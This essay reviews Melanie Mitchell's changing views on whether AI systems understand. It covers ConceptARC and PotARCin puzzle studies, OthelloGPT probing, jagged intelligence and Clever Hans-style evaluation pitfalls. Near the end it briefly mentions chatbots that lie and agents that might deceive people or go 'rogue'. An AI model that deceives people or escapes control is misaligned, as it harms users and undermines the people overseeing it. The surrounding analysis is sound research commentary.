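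With three tries per grid, people averaged between 83% and 97% on every concept. The team had excluded 67 of the 482 participants for failing the easiest puzzles or writing empty or nonsensical explanations. GPT-4 scored no higher than 33% on any concept. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4 better instructions and a solved example, which raised its overall score from 25% to 33%, compared with 91% for people. They concluded that GPT-4 hadn't developed robust, humanlike abstraction. That was a fair judgment of GPT-4, but later models scored higher.

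### Grading the rules

By 2025, o3 could solve 77% of the ConceptARC puzzles on its first try when it received the grids as rows of digits standing for colours. People had solved 73% on their first try. Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, wanted to know whether o3 had solved the puzzles in the way the test's designers intended. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, the score on a test, from *competence*, the general ability the test is meant to measure. The team asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule for each puzzle as well as draw the grid. They graded each rule as intended, as unintended but consistent with the examples, or as wrong.

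In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude stated the same rule in other words. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit representing their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples by coincidence but produced the wrong grid. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the examples.

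An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In a puzzle whose answer is the colour in the middle of a row, Claude got the right answer by finding the digits that appeared least often and picking the second smallest of them.

The table gives the results when the models could also write and run Python code. The last column counts intended rules across all 480 test grids, whether or not the solver drew the grid correctly.

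| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Intended rule, all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Images | 73% | 7% | Unknown |
| o3 | Text | 76% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55% | 19% | 57% |
| o3 | Images | 29% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 6% | 21% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 7% | 39% | 14% |

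When the tasks were given as text, o3 got far more grids right than Claude but did not state the intended rule more often. Comparing only their scores would therefore overestimate o3's lead in the ability that ConceptARC is supposed to measure.

Scores on puzzles presented as images understate what the models could do. Without Python, o3's accuracy fell from 77% to 6% when the puzzles were presented as images. With Python, it found the intended rule for 40% of the grids but drew only 29% correctly. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place, so much of their trouble was in seeing the puzzle rather than working out the rule.

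The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from the 7% figure. The team couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, often because they were unclear or missing. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since the figure is only 9% among the rules the team could classify. But nobody collected rules from people who got the grid wrong, and people saw pictures while the high-scoring models read digits. The team concedes that people working from digits might use some of the same tricks.

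A model's stated rule might also have little to do with how it found its answer. The team could only check this from outside, but they found that the model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of cases. The rules varied between runs, though. When the team ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule got the same grade every time in only about 55% of cases.

### Whether an unintended rule is a failure

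Many rules can fit the same few examples, and Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended ones incorrect. When a model receives digits, their order is a real pattern in the data. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, but the model isn't given this information. To choose between rules, Chollet says solvers should favour a simple one about objects, numbers and shapes over a more complicated one. That is a reasonable standard for humanlike reasoning, though it builds human preferences into the test.

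Whether the rule works on new cases matters more in practice. The study's percentages imply that o3, with text input and access to Python, drew the correct grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The comparison is partly circular, because the answer key follows the intended rule. But a person who shows a machine a few examples also has an intended rule in mind, and a machine that often uses a different rule will sometimes do something the person didn't want.

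The side test with GPT-5.2 suggests that unfamiliar notation lowers scores more generally. When the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", the model's score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so some of the original score came from familiarity with the digits. This is shortcut learning, but it accounts for only part of the score, since GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably never seen used for them.

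A model that solves a task using an unintended rule has failed to form a humanlike abstraction, which is what Mitchell set out to measure, but it doesn't necessarily lack ability. Beger and colleagues accept that scientists may want patterns that aren't humanlike, for instance when studying protein sequences.

### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has really understood a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, accept that models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, and test whether the models can use the same rules in other ways. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term from earlier work on models that can define a concept but can't apply it. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to

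- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it; and
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the standard way. They passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58%, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote, the models passed all five tests between 1% and 8% of the time. These puzzles were also harder, since the models solved only 17% to 64% of them in the standard way.

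Part of the drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 33% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed the individual tests at rates between 74% and 85%. If the tests were independent, it would have passed all five on 34% of the puzzles, but it did so on 47%.

The contradictions are more telling, since it is strange for a solver to write a rule correctly and then be unable to produce an example of it. When a model had written a program that handled all of the puzzle's own grids correctly, it still failed to invent a valid new pair 16% of the time and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. On the new puzzles, the rates were 40% and 30%.

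But each test ran in a fresh session, so the model couldn't see its program and had to infer the rule again. Some of the contradictions may therefore just be inconsistency between attempts. The team checked this on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Giving it the five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it was given one typical test five times. Switching between uses of a rule therefore causes some extra failures, but GPT-5.4 was nearly as likely to fail when it repeated the same use.

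It is also unclear how well people would do on the five tests. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague could solve it in the standard way, but they didn't formally test people, and most people can't write a program. They mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money. Effort clearly matters, because Claude passed all five tests on 38% of the public puzzles when it could reason first and on 22% when it couldn't. All five models also trail the best ones available in late 2026, so the low scores on the new puzzles are weak evidence of what current models could do at full effort.

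### What the models represent internally

A model's answers give indirect evidence of its concepts, and researchers can also look inside the network. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) did both in *ConceptARC at Scale*. The team includes several of Mitchell's co-authors but not Mitchell. They built a puzzle generator and used it to make 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 ConceptARC concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, and these perform worse than the best models.

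The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but its scores ranged from 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid to 33% on puzzles about counting. It solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. A person who understood the rule might make a careless mistake in ten grids, but would probably not fail that often. An average score hides this unreliability, as does a benchmark with only one or two test grids per puzzle.

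To see how the model represented the puzzles, the researchers recorded its internal activity just after it read each puzzle's examples. They measured how often two puzzles that shared a label produced more similar activity than two that didn't. Chance would give 50%. In the layer where the pattern was strongest, the figure was 73% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and about 65% for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept. The result for operations barely changed when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

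This is some evidence that the models have more than superficial tricks, because the same operation can appear in puzzles with very different rules. The researchers observed the activity without altering it, so the result doesn't show that the models use these groupings to find their answers. It also doesn't show that the groupings differ from people's, because nobody has measured whether people group the puzzles by concept, and half of the 16 concepts, such as copying and moving to a boundary, are themselves operations.

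The researchers also trained a much smaller network from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, far above Qwen's 23%. More data can evidently make a network apply such rules more reliably, but people solved most of the original ConceptARC puzzles after seeing two to four examples. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and by that definition, needing so many more examples is a shortfall regardless of the final score.

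## What AI systems have done since 2021, and whether they understand

### Cars, robots and companions

In the abstract of her 2021 paper, Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out much harder to develop than people expected. Some have since advanced more than others.

Driverless cars arrived late and in small numbers. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless taxi rides in several American cities, with a fleet of a couple of thousand cars. One forecast cited in the paper was for 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, so Mitchell was right that the forecasters were overconfident. Her explanation is less well supported. She told Jim Rutt in 2021 that self-driving cars need a deep understanding of human motives, but Waymo's cars drive among people without anything she would probably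 call understanding. Either driving takes less common sense than she thought, or engineers can partly make up for the lack of it with detailed maps, extra sensors and a restricted service area.

Household robots fit her account better. The laundry-folding machine that AI researchers had expected did not appear on time. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot, but it planned to have people guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. One would expect this from Moravec's paradox.

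Conversational companions count against the paper, which listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that people now often treat chatbots as companions, therapists or even romantic partners. She thinks the chatbots' fluency and their use of "I" encourage people to see a mind that isn't there. That may be so, but conversational companions now exist and people want them.

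Legg forecast that AI would pass human level by the mid-2020s. No machine could do the full range of things people can by December 2026, so the forecast looks too early. This fits Mitchell's account only weakly, because AI systems in 2026 are far closer to what Legg predicted than the machines of 1980 were to what Simon predicted, and Legg's later probability distribution had a mean of 2028. Mitchell also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue. No winter has come, but she gave no date for one, so this isn't evidence for or against her account.

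### Mathematics and software

The biggest surprises have been in mathematics. In 2026 an AI model solved the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, interviewing Mitchell for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), said that the model had combined two parts of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried. Mitchell notes in her Yale Review essay that AI systems had also recently earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

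Mitchell told Strogatz that people see pure mathematics as the highest form of intelligence, but that "hard things are easier for machines". These results fit her account of the second fallacy. She also wondered whether the results were like Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which didn't lead to much in other fields.

That comparison is strained, because the model that solved the unit distance problem was one of the latest general-purpose models, the kind that also writes software and answers medical questions. If one training method produces all these skills, success at one is at least some evidence about the others. This somewhat weakens Mitchell's objection to her first fallacy, which is to treat progress on narrow tasks as a step towards general intelligence, because these improvements are more plausibly such steps than most.

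They also weaken what Mitchell used to say about transfer, the ability to apply learning to a new task. Her example, which she discusses in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), was a program that played an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. When someone moved the paddle up a few pixels, the program had to learn the game again. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels rather than the idea of a paddle. In 2021 she told Strogatz that such machines couldn't transfer their "brilliance" to any other domain. When he read this back to her in July 2026, she replied that language models "don't have to transfer anything", because their makers train them on everything, and that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in a field like mathematics.

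This is a fair point about the difficulty of testing transfer, but it means the original claim can no longer be used to predict what AI can't do. A developer who can train a model on nearly everything written about a subject may not need it to transfer very far. The reply works less well for an open problem, since the solution isn't in the training data. Mitchell accepted that successfully joining two unexpected ideas was creative. She compared it with a program by Douglas Lenat, which she thought was called EURISKO, that combined mathematical ideas and produced hundreds of results, most of them junk, for a person to sort through. A modern system, however, can often have a computer check its proof. Mitchell said she didn't know how many wrong paths the model had gone down, or how it had worked out that it was on the right one.

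AI has improved almost as fast at programming. By late 2026 AI agents built on language models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do "end-to-end". The longer estimate runs to January 2027. The Yale Review essay treats his prediction as the latest in a line of rash ones that starts with Simon's.

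Mitchell's best recent example of a failed prediction is Hinton's 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists, even though AI systems could beat doctors on tests of reading scans. Mitchell blames what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the "tyranny of tasks", the habit of judging machines one task at a time. Jobs also require people to work out how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change. The shortage is an imperfect measure of what machines can do, since hospitals also have to deal with regulation and legal liability. But it does show that Hinton's advice was bad, because following it would have made the shortage worse.

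Agents that work alone for a day blur the distinction between tasks and jobs. An agent on a long programming task must break it into parts, notice when something has gone wrong and change its plan, which is much of what Mitchell says separates a job from a task. This counts against her account, though programming is unusually suited to machines because they can run the code to see if it works. Mitchell pointed out to Strogatz that even in physics, many questions are too poorly defined for anything like a proof.

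### Jagged intelligence

The remaining failures are often strange. Mitchell's essay describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to primary-school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, but details like this made all the models in the study do substantially worse.

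This pattern, in which a system excels at some tasks and fails at others that look similar, is called *jagged intelligence*. A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly count kiwis, so people expect one skill to predict another, but with AI it often doesn't. o3's much lower scores on ConceptARC puzzles presented as images suggest that vision is another example. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and no sceptic about AI, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem.

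The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may well ignore the small kiwis. Still, jaggedness supports Mitchell's claim that AI systems don't think the way people do. It is little evidence either way about when they will match people at most work. An unreliable system can be useful wherever checking an answer is easier than producing it, as it is for proofs and much software. Jaggedness is a reason to expect slower adoption where errors are serious and hard to spot, as in medicine.

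The journal chose the essay's title. Mitchell told her newsletter's readers in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". That title is closer to the essay's main question of what kind of intelligence these systems have.

### Two camps and a third possibility

Mitchell had already addressed that question with David Krakauer, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes two camps. One holds that language models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet as well as people. Its members point to the quality of the models' text, their high scores on tests of language and reasoning, and how much they improve as they get larger. The other camp holds that a model trained to predict words learns the form of language without its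 meaning, so that it can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having felt a tickle. This camp's members think the first camp has fallen for the *Eliza effect*, the tendency to see understanding in any machine that produces humanlike language, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

A 2022 survey asked language researchers whether some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. It is striking that so many disagreed with such a weak statement, which covers any future model and almost any sense of "understand". Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, later found that 29% of 303 researchers from several fields considered current language systems intelligent,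 but the two questions are too different to show a trend.

High scores alone can't show which camp is right. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of arguments. One item presented the argument that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose the rights of a citizen for life. BERT had to choose between the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it isn't. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

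In Mitchell and Krakauer's account, human understanding rests on *concepts*, compact mental models of how things cause one another. People can build them from little data and use them to imagine what would happen if something were different. Astronomy has also favored compact causal models, moving from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Newton's single law of gravity. Language models might form concepts like these, or they might be the wrong kind of thing to understand anything. But Mitchell and Krakauer also suggest that a huge system of statistical correlations could achieve what understanding does, or things people can't achieve at all. They ask whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations "shortcuts", and propose that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding.

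If they are right, the question of whether language models understand has no single answer, and it is more useful to ask what each kind of understanding is good for. They expected statistical models to do best on problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited but causes are clear. Research mathematics is a mixed test of this because its vast written record should favour machines, but that record doesn't contain the answer to an open problem.

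### A board inside the network

Some researchers think that language models already contain something like human concepts. Sutskever said in 2023 that a network trained to predict the next word is learning a *world model*. Mitchell defines a world model as a compressed model of how part of the world works that captures causes and can be run forward to make predictions.

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white tiles on an 8×8 board and flip each other's tiles by surrounding them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, OthelloGPT, on 20 million sequences of legal moves. The network received only symbols such as "E3, D3, C5", with no information about a board, players or colours. After training, almost all the moves it produced were legal.

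To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained *probes*, separate programs that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple "linear" probes did badly, while more powerful ones were right about 98% of the time. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) writes that this didn't impress her, because a powerful probe could work out the board from a record of the moves, even if the network had not.

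Neel Nanda, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, and his collaborators then trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty", and accuracy rose to 99.5%. The network had been recording the board from the point of view of whoever had just moved. When the researchers altered this internal record, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, so it was using the record to choose its moves. Mitchell and some colleagues tried and failed to disprove the result, and she says it made her rethink her position.

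Mitchell still doubts that OthelloGPT has a world model like a person's. In 2024, students whom Nanda had helped train examined it more closely and found many narrow rules, each covering a small part of the board. One was roughly that if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are now "yours". Some rules contradicted others, but together they nearly always gave the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics", and she compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy. The heuristics predict accurately but would be little help on a 10×10 board. She concluded in February 2025 that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing.

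The Othello work does rule out the most dismissive view, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens to "Blockhead", philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in a gigantic table. A lookup table has no internal board that an experimenter could alter to change its next move. Beyond that, a small network trained on one game is weak evidence about language models either way. Mitchell suspects that people use bags of heuristics too, and that they form more abstract models because their memory and energy are so limited. If so, machines with far more capacity may need abstraction less, at least until they encounter something very unfamiliar.

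### The lesson of Clever Hans

Much of Mitchell's work is now on how to test such systems, which she and other researchers call "alien intelligences". She thinks AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals, because babies and animals can't explain how they think either. She made this case in a December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and wrote it up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

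Mitchell's favourite cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. People suspected the trainer of cheating, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 declared the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was watching for tiny, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression when the taps reached the right number, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

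Mitchell described a similar case in AI to Strogatz. A system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

She proposes six principles for testing what machines can do:

- Watch for one's own tendency to see human qualities in machines.
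- Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and run control experiments that could reveal another explanation.
- Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust.
- Investigate how the system gets its answers.
- Separate performance from competence, since a system can pass without the general ability or fail in spite of having it.
- Study the errors, and publish results that contradict the hypothesis.

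Psychologists have needed this kind of persistence to check a finding about babies. A 2007 study seemed to show that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second team pointed out that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that babies' choices followed the bouncing. The first team disputed this, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says such exchanges are rare in AI, where conference reviewers tend to dismiss replications as lacking novelty.

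The principles are sound, and most are ordinary scientific practice. But the story of Clever Hans applies poorly to AI's mathematical work in 2026. Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer, and nobody knows the answer to an open problem until it is solved. A hidden clue in the wording also can't make an invalid proof valid. A solution to an open problem is therefore much better evidence of ability than a high score on a published test, though it doesn't show whether the system thinks as a mathematician does or how well it would perform outside mathematics.

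### Mitchell's position in 2026

Mitchell admits that the last five years surprised her, and told Strogatz that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI this far. In 2021 she thought deep-learning systems' errors made it clear that they didn't understand their data in the human sense. She now doubts that there is any single notion of real understanding, and suggests that deep understanding may mean understanding along many dimensions at once. A chatbot, for instance, can write a coherent short story and then answer questions about it in ways that make no sense.

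Mitchell still doubts that AI systems think like humans. In the Yale Review essay, she argues that whatever world models they have "are not like ours", because people explore the world, have bodies and care about what happens to them. Her doubts about reasoning models rest mainly on her group's finding that they often solve abstract puzzles using rules the designers didn't intend. In 2025 she wrote columns for *Science* called "Artificial intelligence learns to reason" and "Why AI chatbots lie to us". Both titles describe AI with the sort of human verb she had warned against, and she announced the first in her newsletter as "AI learns to reason (or does it?)".

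Her essay discusses another view of AI, as a "cultural and social technology" like the printing press or the library. People who hold this view will tend to favor regulating AI like other products, while those who imagine an agent that might deceive people and go "rogue" will want stricter controls, such as limits on computing power. The comparison with a library works well for a chatbot that answers questions, but less well for an agent that spends a day writing and running software. Unlike a library, such an agent acts, and it can do damage even without humanlike motives.

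Mitchell gives no timeline for human-level AI in either the essay or the interview. In 2018 she was certain that the latest predictions would fail. In 2026 she wrote that it was unclear whether anyone was much closer to predicting AI's future accurately. Her son, a doctoral student in machine learning, worries that AI will soon do all the research in his field. When asked whether she would be drawn to the field if she were starting out today, she said she would be worried and didn't know whether she would share his view.

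Strogatz was much less hesitant. He told his co-host that AI would make the important discoveries in science and mathematics "very soon", and that researchers would solve the problems caused by machines' lack of bodies and social lives "before long". He also told Mitchell that her hope of working out how the systems think was "very sweet and very old school". His forecast is about what machines can discover, and they could make those discoveries without understanding them as people do. Bostrom's argument about AI risk likewise depends on what machines can do, not on whether they think like people.

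Mitchell answers that people need to know how a system works to know what it can do and what mistakes it is likely to make. She hopes this knowledge will come from *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of networks' internal workings that produced the Othello results. It matters a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to trust a machine with patients unlike those in its tests, but much less to a mathematician with a proof that a computer has already checked.
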